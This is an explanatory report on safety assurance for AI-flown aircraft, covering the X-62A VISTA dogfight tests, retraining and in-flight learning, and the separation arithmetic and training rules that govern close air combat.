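# Safety assurance for AI flight control near crewed aircraft

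## The AI-flown F-16 and the terms needed

Safety assurance means determining whether a machine is safe enough for a particular use and justifying that conclusion to whoever has to decide. Aviation has long done this, mostly by assuming that engineers can predict what the flight software will do. That assumption does not suit software that has learned to fly by trial and error. The best-known case is a flight on 2 May 2024 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. An AI flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, in mock combat against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, while Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, rode in the X-62A's front seat.

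Copp (2024) covered the flight for the Associated Press in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, which KSL ran as *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader for a historic ride*. Copp reported that the X-62A manoeuvred at more than 550 mph and pulled 5 g, making Kendall's body feel five times its usual weight. The two jets went nearly nose to nose and raced within 1,000 feet of each other. Copp called the AI "still-learning".

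Kendall added some detail on 8 May. DefenseScoop reported in *Air Force's Kendall* (2024) that the flight tested the AI in ten or a dozen situations and that Kendall started it each time with a button on the stick. The flight used three versions of the AI. The opposing pilot had "2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In F-16 Dogfight, AI and Human Pilots Are 'Roughly an Even Fight'*. The quotation in that title is Kendall's.

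The 1,000-foot figure comes from the Associated Press. The Air Force's account, *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*, by Hatch and Kozaitis, gives no distance. It says that Kendall and the safety pilot in the back seat did not touch the controls during "several test runs against an adversary aircraft". Another version of the article, *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, also by Hatch and Kozaitis, says they did not touch the controls during the entire flight. That is hard to reconcile with Kendall's description, because if the AI flew in a dozen separate bursts, someone or something else had to fly the jet in between.

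### The aircraft and the programme

The X-62A began as a two-seat F-16D and first flew in its experimental form in 1992, under the name VISTA. The US Air Force Test Pilot School used it to imitate other aircraft. An onboard computer changed how the jet responded to the stick, so students could practise on an aircraft with what chief test pilot William Gray called "dangerously poor flying qualities". Almost a thousand students and staff had done so by June 2021, when the Air Force renamed the jet, according to Casem's *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A*. The "X" marks an aircraft meant for testing radical designs.

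All this made the jet unusually well suited to being flown by an AI. It already had a way to let unfamiliar software fly it and a second seat for someone who could take back control. The specifications on Edwards Air Force Base's *X62A Vista* page list the crew as "pilot and safety pilot". An upgrade completed in 2022 added a module through which an outside program could command the aircraft.

The AI came largely from Air Combat Evolution, a programme that began in 2019 at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The programme used dogfighting (combat at a range where the pilots can see each other's aircraft) as its test problem. The longer-term idea was for an AI to do the close manoeuvring while the human on board supervised several aircraft.

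The AI-flown F-16 followed a contest in simulation, where a collision could not kill anyone. In August 2020, eight teams entered their AI agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials, and the winner, from a small Maryland company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5-0. The pilot had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. But programme manager Dan Javorsek qualified the result, crediting the AI with winning "in this limited environment", according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

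Twelve real flights followed between 1 and 16 December 2022, shared between Air Combat Evolution and an Air Force Research Laboratory programme on longer-range combat. All the opponents were simulated. Lockheed Martin, the X-62A's developer, announced that an AI had flown the jet for "more than 17 hours". Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) at one point describes this as a single "17-plus hour flight", but the figure makes far more sense as a total. Over 12 flights, it averages about 85 minutes each, not far from the hour that Kendall spent in the air.

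Four organisations flew different agents for DARPA that December. On the 9th, a pilot handed the jet to one AI, and less than two hours later it took off again with a different one, Breaking Defense reported. Ryan Hefron, by then the programme's manager, said in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that the team met no major issues but "did encounter some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he thought was to be expected. Because of such differences, a perfect record in a simulator can't establish that an agent is safe in the air.

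The first AI dogfight against a crewed F-16 took place in September 2023, in tests that DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes as the first of their kind anywhere. The pilots began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose attacks in which the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet "at 1,200 miles per hour", according to the Air Force's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The 1,000-foot figure comes from Kendall's flight the following May. Kohler doesn't specify whether 1,200 mph is the speed of one jet or the closing speed, the rate at which the gap between the two shrank. Closing speed fits better, since two fighters meeting head-on at around 600 mph each would close at about that rate.

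Kohler also gives the programme's most quoted statistic, that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, or about 4,800 lines per flight. DefenseScoop dates these flights from December 2022 to September 2023, so they include flights against simulated opponents, not only dogfights with a crewed jet. The line count also doesn't measure how much the AI itself changed, because retraining a neural network changes the numbers inside it and may not require any code changes.

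Testing has continued since. AI flew the X-62A in 27 intercepts of airborne targets, which D'Urso (2026) describes in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. In July, DARPA (2026) announced tests in Florida of AI agents flying modified standard F-16s.

### What the AI controls, and how it learns

A flight controller turns an intention, such as "roll left" or "hold this height", into movements of the aircraft's control surfaces. It does this many times a second, checking each time what the aircraft is doing. Unlike some aircraft, the F-16 can't fly without one, because its designers gave up some natural stability for agility, and the jet won't settle back by itself after a disturbance. A flight control computer holds it steady. Search (2025), a test pilot, explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the pilot only sends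 that computer a "request".

In Air Combat Evolution, the AI agent commanded stick, rudder and throttle as a pilot would, while conventional software still determined how far each control surface should move. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested their own software on the X-62A in September 2024, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes the route its commands took. The added module passes the aircraft's state to the experimental program and receives commands back, which in this test were how many g to pull and how fast to roll. It converts the g command into a pitch rate, and lower layers calculate the positions of the elevator, ailerons and rudder, so the experimental program never moves a surface directly.

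The agent didn't have to find its opponent either. According to Search, the X-62A's agents received the other aircraft's data ready-made, whereas an operational aircraft would have to work it out from radar and cameras. The flights therefore tested the AI's close manoeuvring only with the other jet's position supplied.

The usual way to produce such an agent is reinforcement learning. The agent, typically a neural network, starts out knowing nothing useful. It tries actions in a simulator, a formula awards it points, and the training program adjusts the network so that actions which led to more points become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that takes in the current situation and puts out an action. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain how they trained the agent that came second in 2020.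 Slightly simplified, their training looked for the policy that makes this sum as large as possible:

average over many simulated fights of Σ [ r(t) + α · H(t) ]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, H(t) measures how varied the agent's choices are at that time, and α sets how much that variety counts. The second term encourages variety because an agent that always repeats its best move so far never discovers a better one. The agent has to take chances to learn, which is a good reason to train it where crashes do no harm.

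What an agent learns then depends on what earns it points. In the Trials it scored by doing damage, which required pointing its nose almost straight at the opponent from between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − d) / 2,500, so it doubled from 0.4 at 2,000 feet to 0.8 at 1,000 feet and reached its maximum of 1 at 500 feet. An agent trained on this formula alone would learn to get close, and only the lack of points below 500 feet would discourage it from getting too close. Pope and colleagues added rewards of their own to guide the learning, and the agents that flew in 2023 and 2024 may well have trained on quite different ones. The formula still clearly illustrates that an agent has no reason to keep a safety margin that isn't written into its reward.

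Their agent sent commands 50 times per simulated second, using data free of sensor error. It consisted of three specialised policies and a fourth that chose among them, each a network with 12,288 artificial neurons in its hidden layer. An engineer can read every number in such a network and still be unable to predict what it will do in an untested situation.

### Hazard, risk and permission to fly

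A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident. An example is two jets on converging paths when the AI flying one of them is about to turn late. Risk combines how bad the accident would be with how likely it is. People often use the two words interchangeably, but the difference matters here because most precautions reduce the risk without removing the hazard.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of putting the jets on a collision course in each mock engagement. Over 12 engagements, the chance is roughly 1 in 830. A safeguard that catches 99 out of 100 such errors in time would reduce the chance of a collision to about 1 in 83,000. The AI would still make errors at the same rate, so the improvement depends entirely on the safeguard. Someone would have to show that it catches 99 out of 100 errors when the jets are 1,000 feet apart, not just at greater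 distances.

Airworthiness is the fitness of an aircraft, in a given configuration, to fly safely within given limits. For an AI-flown aircraft, it's unclear whether "configuration" includes the agent. Suppose an X-62A is in perfect mechanical order, but its agent turns the wrong way one time in fifty. If the agent must also be fit to fly, the aircraft isn't airworthy. If the judgement rests on the airframe, the conventional flight software and a reliable way to disconnect the agent, the aircraft might be airworthy, provided the limits leave enough room for the disconnection to work.

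Test approval is permission to fly named tests with a specified aircraft, set of manoeuvres, block of airspace and people on board. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a design meets the safety rules for service. Any qualified crew can then fly that design wherever the rules allow, without a test team monitoring them. The May 2024 flight needed test approval and provides very little evidence about certification. Kendall was enthusiastic after the flight but still called the technology "not quite ready yet". In Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Air Force Secretary Kendall Flies in AI-piloted X-62A VISTA* (2024), John Clark, who ran the company's Skunk Works division, spoke of using the X-62A "to establish AI certification standards", which implies that those standards did not yet exist.

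The people who approved these flights therefore had no certificate to rely on. They also could not have relied on long experience with the agent, because engineers could replace it within hours and Kendall tried three versions in one flight. If nobody can vouch for the AI, what are the approvers vouching for when it flies?

After the December 2022 flights, an official at the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could update its agents and fly them again within hours, without airworthiness or safety issues. The official credited the design of the X-62A's safety trips, which automatically disconnect the experimental controller when the aircraft nears a set limit. According to Kohler, machine learning had stayed out of flight-critical systems because of high risk and "lack of independent control", whereas on the X-62A a safety pilot can switch the AI off independently. On this view, the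 approval covers everything around the agent, and the agent itself may be wrong at any moment. But after a bad controller is switched off, a pilot or another system still has to turn the aircraft away from the other jet in the time the remaining distance allows.

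## What "still learning" means for a flight controller

Copp called the X-62A's software "still-learning". This could have meant that engineers changed the AI in a laboratory overnight, or that the AI's behaviour was changing during the dogfight, with Kendall on board. The difference matters for safety because engineers can test a change made on the ground before anyone flies with it.

### Frozen, retrained or learning in flight

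Training a neural network changes its parameters, the numbers stored in it. Once a network works well enough, engineers can freeze the parameters for good, so that every aircraft carries exactly the network they tested. They can also freeze the parameters during each flight but retrain the network on the ground between flights. Or they can let the controller change its own parameters in the air, which is in-flight learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) similarly distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI.

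Gain scheduling, an older technique, changes a controller's settings in flight without learning. The same movement of a control surface has more effect at high speed than at low speed, so engineers store a table of settings, and the flight computer looks up the right one as speed and height change. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) treats this as only a partial form of adaptive control. For safety purposes it belongs with the frozen models, because engineers wrote every entry beforehand and could test each one.

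### How the X-62A's agents changed

The X-62A's agents were almost certainly frozen in the air and retrained on the ground. According to the Associated Press report on KSL, the software learned from millions of data points in a simulator, then flew, and the flight data went back into the simulator for more training. The Air Force Research Laboratory described the same cycle for its own agents in December 2022, and said engineers could switch between agents on board within minutes.

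Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes how the company developed the agents it flew on the X-62A. The agents trained in millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of steadily stronger opponents. Before a live flight, they had to win more than 90% of their offensive fights, survive more than 90% of their defensive ones, and pass tests on real aircraft hardware on the ground. After each flight, engineers and test pilots discussed what the agent had done, and the engineers refined it on a "sortie-to-sortie basis".

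None of these accounts states outright that the parameters stayed fixed in flight, but they probably did. An agent that needs millions of fights a day to improve would learn almost nothing from the ten or a dozen situations in Kendall's flight. Some small part of an agent could still have adapted in the air, but the developers don't describe any such adaptation.

In early flights, for example, pilots noticed that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, and they suggested a rule of thumb tying its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers built the rule into the training, and Shield AI reports immediate improvements in precision and safety at the next test events.

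Lockheed Martin used a similar cycle in Have Remy, a project with the Test Pilot School. When the X-62A received a simulated missile warning, an AI took evasive action without pilot input. The flights took place in late 2025, according to Defense One (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that the school's students flew the agents in more than 100 test points (individual planned trials). Training took hours and used billions of simulated missions. Engineers reproduced the AI's flight behavior in simulation, then wrote, debugged and tested updates within hours and sent them to the aircraft.

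Lockheed Martin describes the AI as able to "decide, act, and adapt alongside human pilots". "Adapt" could mislead here, because the company goes on to describe engineers changing the AI on the ground. It also doesn't say how many versions flew, and The Aviationist found it unclear whether the project repeated the loop of flying and retraining many times or went through it once. The number of versions matters because a hundred test points would be a fair amount of evidence about one agent, but would average only five per agent if spread over 20. The same uncertainty applies to the 27 intercepts over eight flights that Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports.

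### Memory and side effects

A frozen network can still change its behavior during a flight. Some networks have a memory, a set of values that they update at every step and use to compute the next command. Search reports that an Air Force and MIT team took one such design, called a liquid time-constant network, from training to live flight within six months in the Air Combat Evolution program.

A much simpler memory is enough to show the effect. Let it be a single number h, which starts at 0 and which the agent updates 50 times a second:

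new h = 0.999 × old h + 0.001 × x

Here x is 1 when the opponent is turning left and 0 otherwise. If the opponent keeps turning left, h passes 0.5 after about 14 seconds and reaches 0.78 after 30. If the agent aims further left whenever h is above 0.5, it will respond to the same position differently later in the fight than it did early on, although the parameters 0.999 and 0.001 never change.

Such an agent is still one version, so test results for it still apply. But testers must cover different histories as well as different positions, and a two-minute fight at this rate contains 6,000 steps. Clearing the memory each time the pilot engages the agent would help, because no history could then be longer than one engagement.

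Retraining causes a different difficulty, because a correction to one manoeuvre can spoil another. Imagine an agent that decides how hard to turn from two measurements, p and q:

turn in g = a × p + b × q

Both parameters, a and b, start at 2. In a gun attack p is 1 and q is 2, so the agent pulls 6 g. In a defensive turn p is 2 and q is 1, so it also pulls 6 g. Pilots find the attack too aggressive and ask for 5 g. A standard training step changes each parameter in proportion to the measurement it multiplies, which lowers a to 1.8 and b to 1.6. The agent now pulls 5 g in the attack, but it also pulls only 5.2 g in the defensive turn, which reduces its turn rate by about 14% in a level turn at the same airspeed.

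The defence got weaker as an unintended side effect of sharing its parameters with the attack. An engineer can work out such an effect on paper when there are only two parameters, but manoeuvres in a real network share thousands, so the practical course is to test for it. Shield AI reports an improvement in gun attacks but doesn't give before-and-after results for defensive manoeuvres, so it's unclear whether anything else got worse.

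### Why the evidence belongs to one version

The worry about retraining can be set out as a short argument:

1. A flight test is evidence about the version of the agent that flew.
2. Retraining produces a new version.
3. Nobody can tell by inspecting the changed parameters which situations the new version will handle differently.
4. So the old evidence no longer supports the agent that is about to fly, unless something carries it over.

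The first premise may seem too strict. Nobody discards a human pilot's record after every lesson. And if 20 successive agents from the same training process have flown safely, that is some reason to expect the next one to fly safely too.

This is some reason for confidence, but the evidence is about the training process and holds only as long as that process stays much the same. Shield AI's engineers changed the process when they added a rule about closing speed. The comparison with human pilots is also weaker than it looks. Instructors have watched many people learn to fly and have a good idea of how a lesson can go wrong, but nobody has that kind of experience with these agents.

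If the premise holds, the X-62A's flight record provides less evidence than it seems to. Kendall's flight used three versions in ten or a dozen situations, so an even split would have given each about four, far too few to draw any conclusions about rare errors. The 21 flights up to September 2023 are a respectable number for the aircraft and its test team, but an agent retrained since the last of them has not flown at all.

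### What could carry the evidence over

Engineers can use regression tests, rerunning a fixed set of tests on each new version to check that nothing has got worse. This is easy in simulation, but the overall score can improve while individual results deteriorate. Suppose the old agent wins 920 of 1,000 test fights and the new one wins 930. The new agent's 70 losses could all be fights that the old agent won. A careful team would compare the results fight by fight and keep some fights out of training, so that the agent couldn't learn to do well only on the test.

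Even then, the tests cover only the situations someone included, and most of the testing happens in a simulator. In December 2022, DARPA's agents behaved somewhat differently in the air than in simulation, and Shield AI also found that the two didn't match exactly. Have Remy partly addressed this with monitoring software that measured how closely an agent's flying matched its simulated performance. If one version matches closely, that is a good reason to trust the simulator more for the next version, at least in the conditions the first one flew in.

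Another approach is to limit how much a new agent's commands may differ from the old agent's in any given situation. This is better than limiting the change in the parameters, because a small change in a parameter can have a large effect on a command. But even with a limit of 0.1 g, the two flight paths can separate quickly, since an extra 0.1 g in one direction moves an aircraft about 160 feet in ten seconds and 640 feet in twenty. The agent then has a different position to respond to, and the two flights can drift further apart. The allowances also add up, so after 20 updates the commands could differ from the original agent's by 2 g. Someone would also have to prove that the limit holds for every possible input, which is hard for a large network.

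Limits outside the AI look the most promising, because retraining doesn't alter them. Shield AI's flights had "knock-it-off" rules for stopping a fight, including a minimum height of 10,000 feet, that applied whichever agent was flying. The Air Force Research Laboratory official made the same point by crediting the safety trips for the quick return to flight. Rushby's version of the idea, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, is a guardrail. An untrusted controller can operate freely within set bounds, and a certified controller takes over when the aircraft reaches them.

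This works only if the guardrail can handle whatever the new agent does on reaching it. A trip that leaves the pilot three seconds to recover from a cautious agent may leave two with an aggressive one, so testing with the cautious agent isn't enough. Engineers have to design the trip for the worst commands the aircraft would accept from any agent.

The software around the agent also has to stay the same. By Edwards Air Force Base's count, the team made 100,000 lines of changes, all to flight-critical software. If any of those changes affected the safety trips, the team also needed new evidence about the trips.

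### Controllers that learned in the air

In-flight learning makes safety assurance harder because the controller changes during the flight, so nobody can test the new version first. Engineers have still been trying it on crewed aircraft since the 1960s, when they tested it on the X-15, a rocket plane that flew to the edge of space.

The X-15 passed from dense air, where its control surfaces had a strong effect, to air so thin that they had almost none. The third X-15 carried the MH-96, a Honeywell controller that adjusted its own gain, meaning how strongly it moved the controls in response to an error. It raised the gain until the aircraft began to oscillate slightly, then lowered it. This made the controls as responsive as possible but kept them close to the point of instability. The MH-96 had no neural network, but it changed a few of its own settings in flight.

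On 15 November 1967 an electrical disturbance degraded the X-15's controls during the climb. The aircraft drifted off its heading near the top of the flight and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, came out of the spin into a steep dive. The MH-96 adaptive controller was by then driving a violent oscillation in pitch, and it didn't lower the gain as its designers had intended it to. The aircraft broke up and Adams died. The investigators also blamed distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo, so the controller was only part of the cause. But the same mechanism set the gain and protected against setting it too high, and when it failed, nothing independent corrected it.

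NASA and Boeing introduced neural networks more gradually on a modified F-15B between 1999 and 2009. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the programme. The first flights used networks trained in advance to estimate how the aircraft would respond to its controls. In 2003 the networks updated those estimates in flight, but the flight controls didn't make full use of them. This was a sensible precaution because researchers could see what the software learned without depending on it.

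In flights from 2006 to 2008, the learning did affect how the aircraft flew. A conventional controller used a model of the aircraft to calculate the necessary control movements, and a neural network learned in flight to correct the model's errors. Pilots flew with and without the network under simulated damage and control-surface faults. With structural damage, the network clearly improved pitch control. With control-surface faults, the results ranged from a slight improvement in pitch to occasional pilot-induced oscillations in roll, in which the pilot's corrections sustain the motion they are meant to stop.

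The engineers responded by restraining the learning. They changed the network's inputs, added a term that shrank its parameters at each update, and set dead zones in which small errors caused no learning. Results had improved markedly by 2009, according to Emami and colleagues. In its next project, NASA looked for adaptive controllers that were simpler and easier to verify.

More recent tests used reinforcement learning itself in flight, on a Cessna Citation II business jet that Delft University of Technology and the Netherlands Aerospace Centre use for research. In *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024), the controller started each trial with no training and no model of the aircraft. For about 20 seconds, it moved the controls in a set pattern while fitting a simple model to the aircraft's response. It then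 estimated how its errors would add up over time, improved its policy to reduce that total, and tried to follow a commanded pitch or roll rate.

The team limited the controller to either pitch or roll at any one time. It followed automatic commands with no pilot input and worked through an experimental control system that was already certified. Engineers watched its data live and, after each trial, erased everything it had learned, which largely dealt with the problem of versions. Every trial of a given set-up began with the same software in the same state, so repeated trials were evidence about one fixed learning procedure. This would not be true of a controller that kept what it learned from one flight to the next.

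*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team prepared the controller for flight. A search program looked for the combination of errors in the simulated aircraft, such as a shifted centre of gravity or weaker controls, that made the controller perform worst, and the engineers then tuned the learning against that case. This is a good way to test a controller whose final parameters nobody knows, because it tests the learning procedure. However, the team had to drop a planned simulation with the flight hardware, and it left four of its 15 requirements unchecked, including those on turbulence and engine failure.

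In the first ten trials, the controller learned for a while and then froze its parameters in flight. Five of these trials failed. In two of the failures, the model had got the effect of the elevator backwards, and freezing it preserved the mistake. The team then let the learning continue throughout, and the next 11 trials all succeeded. The improvement can't be attributed entirely to continuous learning, because the engineers had also changed the test manoeuvres and gained experience. Still, the failures show the risk of using a frozen model without testing it after the freeze, as these trials did.

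In six of the last 15 trials, in December 2023, the pilots made the test harder by changing the flaps or landing gear while the controller was learning. The controller handled a landing gear change once and 15 degrees of flap three times, but failed both times the pilots extended the flaps to 40 degrees. Over the whole campaign, 29 of 36 trials met the team's criteria, which is encouraging for an experiment but far below what an airliner would need.

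Certification has so far kept such controllers out of service. In 2008, Jacklin blamed the certification process for the absence of truly adaptive flight control from commercial aircraft, and in 2024 Konatala and colleagues wrote that no such system had FAA certification. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a study NASA commissioned from the avionics company Rockwell Collins and a research firm, classified the main adaptive methods and identified the obstacles to certifying each. The basic conflict is that engineers seeking certification are expected to specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it enters service, while a controller that learns in flight develops part of its behaviour afterwards.

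A guardrail eases that conflict in normal flight. But the best reason for in-flight learning is to save a damaged aircraft, which may have to fly outside the bounds that suit an undamaged one. Rushby's answer is to remove the guardrail after damage, but Rushby considers automatic removal impossible to certify and thinks pilots would never remove it manually.

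## What a thousand feet of separation allows

A guardrail or a safety pilot can prevent a collision only if there is still time to turn away. Two aircraft can close the 1,000 feet reported for Kendall's flight in half a second or in 20 seconds, depending on how they are moving.

### From distance to time

Slant range is the straight-line distance between two aircraft, including any difference in height. If one jet is 800 feet to the side of another and 600 feet above it, the slant range is 1,000 feet. Together with the closing speed, it gives the time to collision:

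time to collision = slant range / closing speed

This assumes that the aircraft are on course to hit each other and that neither changes speed or direction.

Kohler gives a speed of 1,200 mph for the head-on passes of September 2023, which is probably the closing speed. At 1,200 mph, or 1,760 feet per second, the jets would close 1,000 feet in 0.57 seconds and 2,000 feet in 1.14 seconds. Some news reports took the figure to be the speed of one jet. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the X-62A flew at 1,200 mph, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* put its speed at Mach 2, which is about an F-16's top speed. If both jets had flown at 1,200 mph, the closing times would halve, but pilots don't usually dogfight near top speed.

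If one jet starts accelerating sideways at a constant 5 g (161 feet per second squared) the moment the danger appears, it moves half the acceleration times the square of the time, which is 26 feet in 0.57 seconds and 104 feet in 1.14 seconds. An F-16's wings span about 33 feet, so 26 feet isn't enough for two jets meeting exactly head-on with wings level to pass side by side.

Even these figures overstate how far the jet can move. An aircraft has to roll before it can turn left or right. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) includes this constraint in its equations of motion. If the roll takes half a second and the turn starts only then, the jet moves less than five inches sideways in the remaining 0.07 seconds. Pulling straight up needs no roll, but gravity cancels one of the five g, so the jet rises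 21 feet.

Pilots also need time to react. Kendall put the best pilot's reaction time at "a few tenths of a second", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). A delay of 0.3 seconds cuts the 26 feet to 6 and the 104 feet to 56. Kendall expected an AI to react within a microsecond, which would nearly eliminate the delay, but the jet would still take just as long to roll.

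If one jet closes on another from behind at 50 feet per second, it takes 20 seconds to cover the same 1,000 feet. If the pilot takes two seconds to notice and then slows at a gentle quarter of a g, the jet stops closing with about 740 feet to spare. Pilots in formation can therefore correct their separation as they go, but they have to set it up before a head-on pass.

Formation flight leaves this much time only while both aircraft fly steadily. Two jets flying side by side, 1,000 feet apart, have a closing speed of zero. If one turns into the other at 5 g, it covers the gap in about 3.5 seconds. That is six times as long as in the head-on case, but much less than 20 seconds.

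The closest distance in a flight doesn't measure how near the jets came to colliding, because their closing speed at that point is always zero. Two jets flying in opposite directions on parallel tracks 1,000 feet apart will pass at 1,000 feet even if neither changes course. An AI that turned the wrong way half a second before the pass would bring them only about 20 feet closer, so half a second is too little time to cause a collision, as well as too little to escape one.

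The dangerous errors happen earlier. At 5 g, the AI takes 3.5 seconds to cross a 1,000-foot offset, and 3.5 seconds before the pass the jets are still more than a mile apart. A safety pilot who waits until the other aircraft looks close will therefore react too late.

### The rules for human pilots

Fighter pilots have practised against each other for decades under rules meant to keep such errors from becoming collisions. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) requires aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart in any direction during air-to-air manoeuvring. The minimum rises to 1,000 feet at night, in bad weather, for student pilots in basic and qualification training, and for large aircraft such as bombers and tankers. It is 1,500 feet for night exercises in which the defender's manoeuvres are fixed in advance. Kendall's flight kept twice the ordinary daytime minimum,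 and the 2023 dogfights kept four times that minimum.

At 1,760 feet per second, crossing 500 feet takes 0.28 seconds, enough time to move about six feet sideways at 5 g. Pilots therefore can't wait until they reach the bubble to start avoiding the other aircraft. They have to aim from the start to miss by more than 500 feet, and other rules require this.

The most important of these rules concern head-on attacks. Aspect is the direction of an attack, measured as an angle from the target's tail, so 180 degrees is dead ahead. A pilot must stop any gun attack from an aspect above 135 degrees once the slant range is below 9,000 feet. A pilot making a head-on missile attack with the nose pointed straight at the target must also break off before 9,000 feet, then manoeuvre hard to stay outside the bubble.

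The manual gives no derivation for the 9,000 feet, but the arithmetic supports it. Covering that distance at 1,760 feet per second takes 5.1 seconds. A pilot needs 0.3 seconds to react, half a second to roll, and 2.5 seconds to move 500 feet sideways at 5 g, which leaves nearly two seconds.

Agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials scored only within 3,000 feet, so every head-on shot that scored would have broken this rule. An agent that had learned to win in the Trials had to unlearn those shots before it could safely meet a real aircraft.

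When two aircraft approach head-on, each must pass to the right, unless doing so would make their paths cross. The aircraft with its nose higher should try to go above the other. The benefit comes from both aircraft following the same convention. If two jets 2,000 feet apart both turn right at 5 g, they move 208 feet apart by the time they pass, ignoring any delay. If one turns right and the other left, they move to the same side and gain no separation. An AI with excellent reflexes could therefore still hit an aircraft whose pilot was following the rules if it turned the wrong way.

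Pilots must also assume that their opponents can't see them and may manoeuvre unpredictably. An attacker who loses sight of the defender must turn away from the defender's last known position. A defender who has lost sight of the attacker and no longer has a clear idea of the situation must fly predictably.

Two radio calls stop a fight. "Knock it off" ends the whole exercise, for example when a dangerous situation is developing, an aircraft has a serious fault or someone has lost track of what is going on. Everyone stops manoeuvring, acknowledges in turn, moves to a safe height and waits for clearance to resume. "Terminate" ends one engagement when safety isn't at stake, and the reasons for calling it include coming inside the minimum range. A pilot can also signal "terminate" by rocking the wings. Neither call could prevent an imminent collision, because the two jets would close by 1,760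 feet during a one-second call.

The rules are stricter for crewed aircraft flying near remotely piloted ones. Only a crew in both radio and visual contact may use a 1,000-foot bubble. This rule may not apply to the X-62A, which carries pilots, but an uncrewed successor might well need the larger bubble.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's definition of a near mid-air collision also uses 500 feet. It covers incidents in which aircraft come closer than that and could have collided, as well as any incident, at any distance, in which a pilot or crew member reports a collision hazard. The distances reported for the X-62A's dogfights wouldn't qualify by themselves. The 500-foot test doesn't account for closing speed, so 450 feet counts the same in a slow overtake as in a head-on pass.

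Distance is still a useful measure of failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a search for conditions in which a collision-avoidance system fails to prevent a near mid-air collision between two simulated aircraft. The simulation models the sensors, the pilots' responses, and the aircraft's starting positions and movement. It draws the encounters from a statistical model of traffic in US airspace, so good results would be weak evidence of how the system would perform in dogfights.

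### Whether the AI followed the rules

According to DefenseScoop, the Air Combat Evolution team developed new ways to train agents to comply with safety requirements and to test whether they did. The requirements covered the aircraft's flight limits, collisions with the ground and other aircraft, and the combat training rules. In early simulations, the agents didn't have to avoid overstressing the aircraft. Engineers added that rule before the live flights, Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Live flights began only after simulations showed that the agents were routinely safe.

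An agent trained with a penalty for breaking a rule may still break it if the expected reward outweighs the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gains 0.8 points by holding a shot for another second and loses 10 points if it enters the 500-foot bubble. Training will favour holding the shot whenever the chance of entering the bubble is below 8%. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points lowers that threshold to 0.08%, but the agent may then rarely get close enough to fight. The programme hasn't published its rewards and may have handled this trade-off differently.

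The results were good, though limited. James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, said there were "no violations of the training rules" in the test campaign, according to The Debrief's *DARPA’s Groundbreaking “ACE” Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight*. Kohler adds that the safety pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

This is evidence that the training worked, but its strength is hard to judge. Neither account gives the number of engagements, so we can't calculate a rate. They also don't give the number of times the automatic safety trips disconnected an agent, which matters because a trip may stop an agent before it breaks a rule. Valpiani credited the X-62A's safety features with letting the team take more technical risk.

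The flights also tested the two most relevant rules to very different degrees. If the closest approach was 2,000 feet, the agents never came near the 500-foot limit, so the flights can't show how the agents would behave close to it. The nose-to-nose engagements probably tested the 9,000-foot rule much harder, because an agent had to give up a shot that its earlier training might have favoured.

Human compliance with training rules isn't perfect either. Valpiani told Air & Space Forces Magazine that F-16s and F/A-18s had been in dozens of mid-air collisions over the last few decades.

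### Knowing where the other aircraft is

An agent can keep its distance only if it has the other aircraft's position. The X-62A got this information from the other aircraft. Both jets carried training pods that measured position and timing, and the X-62A's AI used the data to choose its manoeuvres, according to Cubic (2024), which makes the pods. TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* reports that the jets exchanged data throughout.

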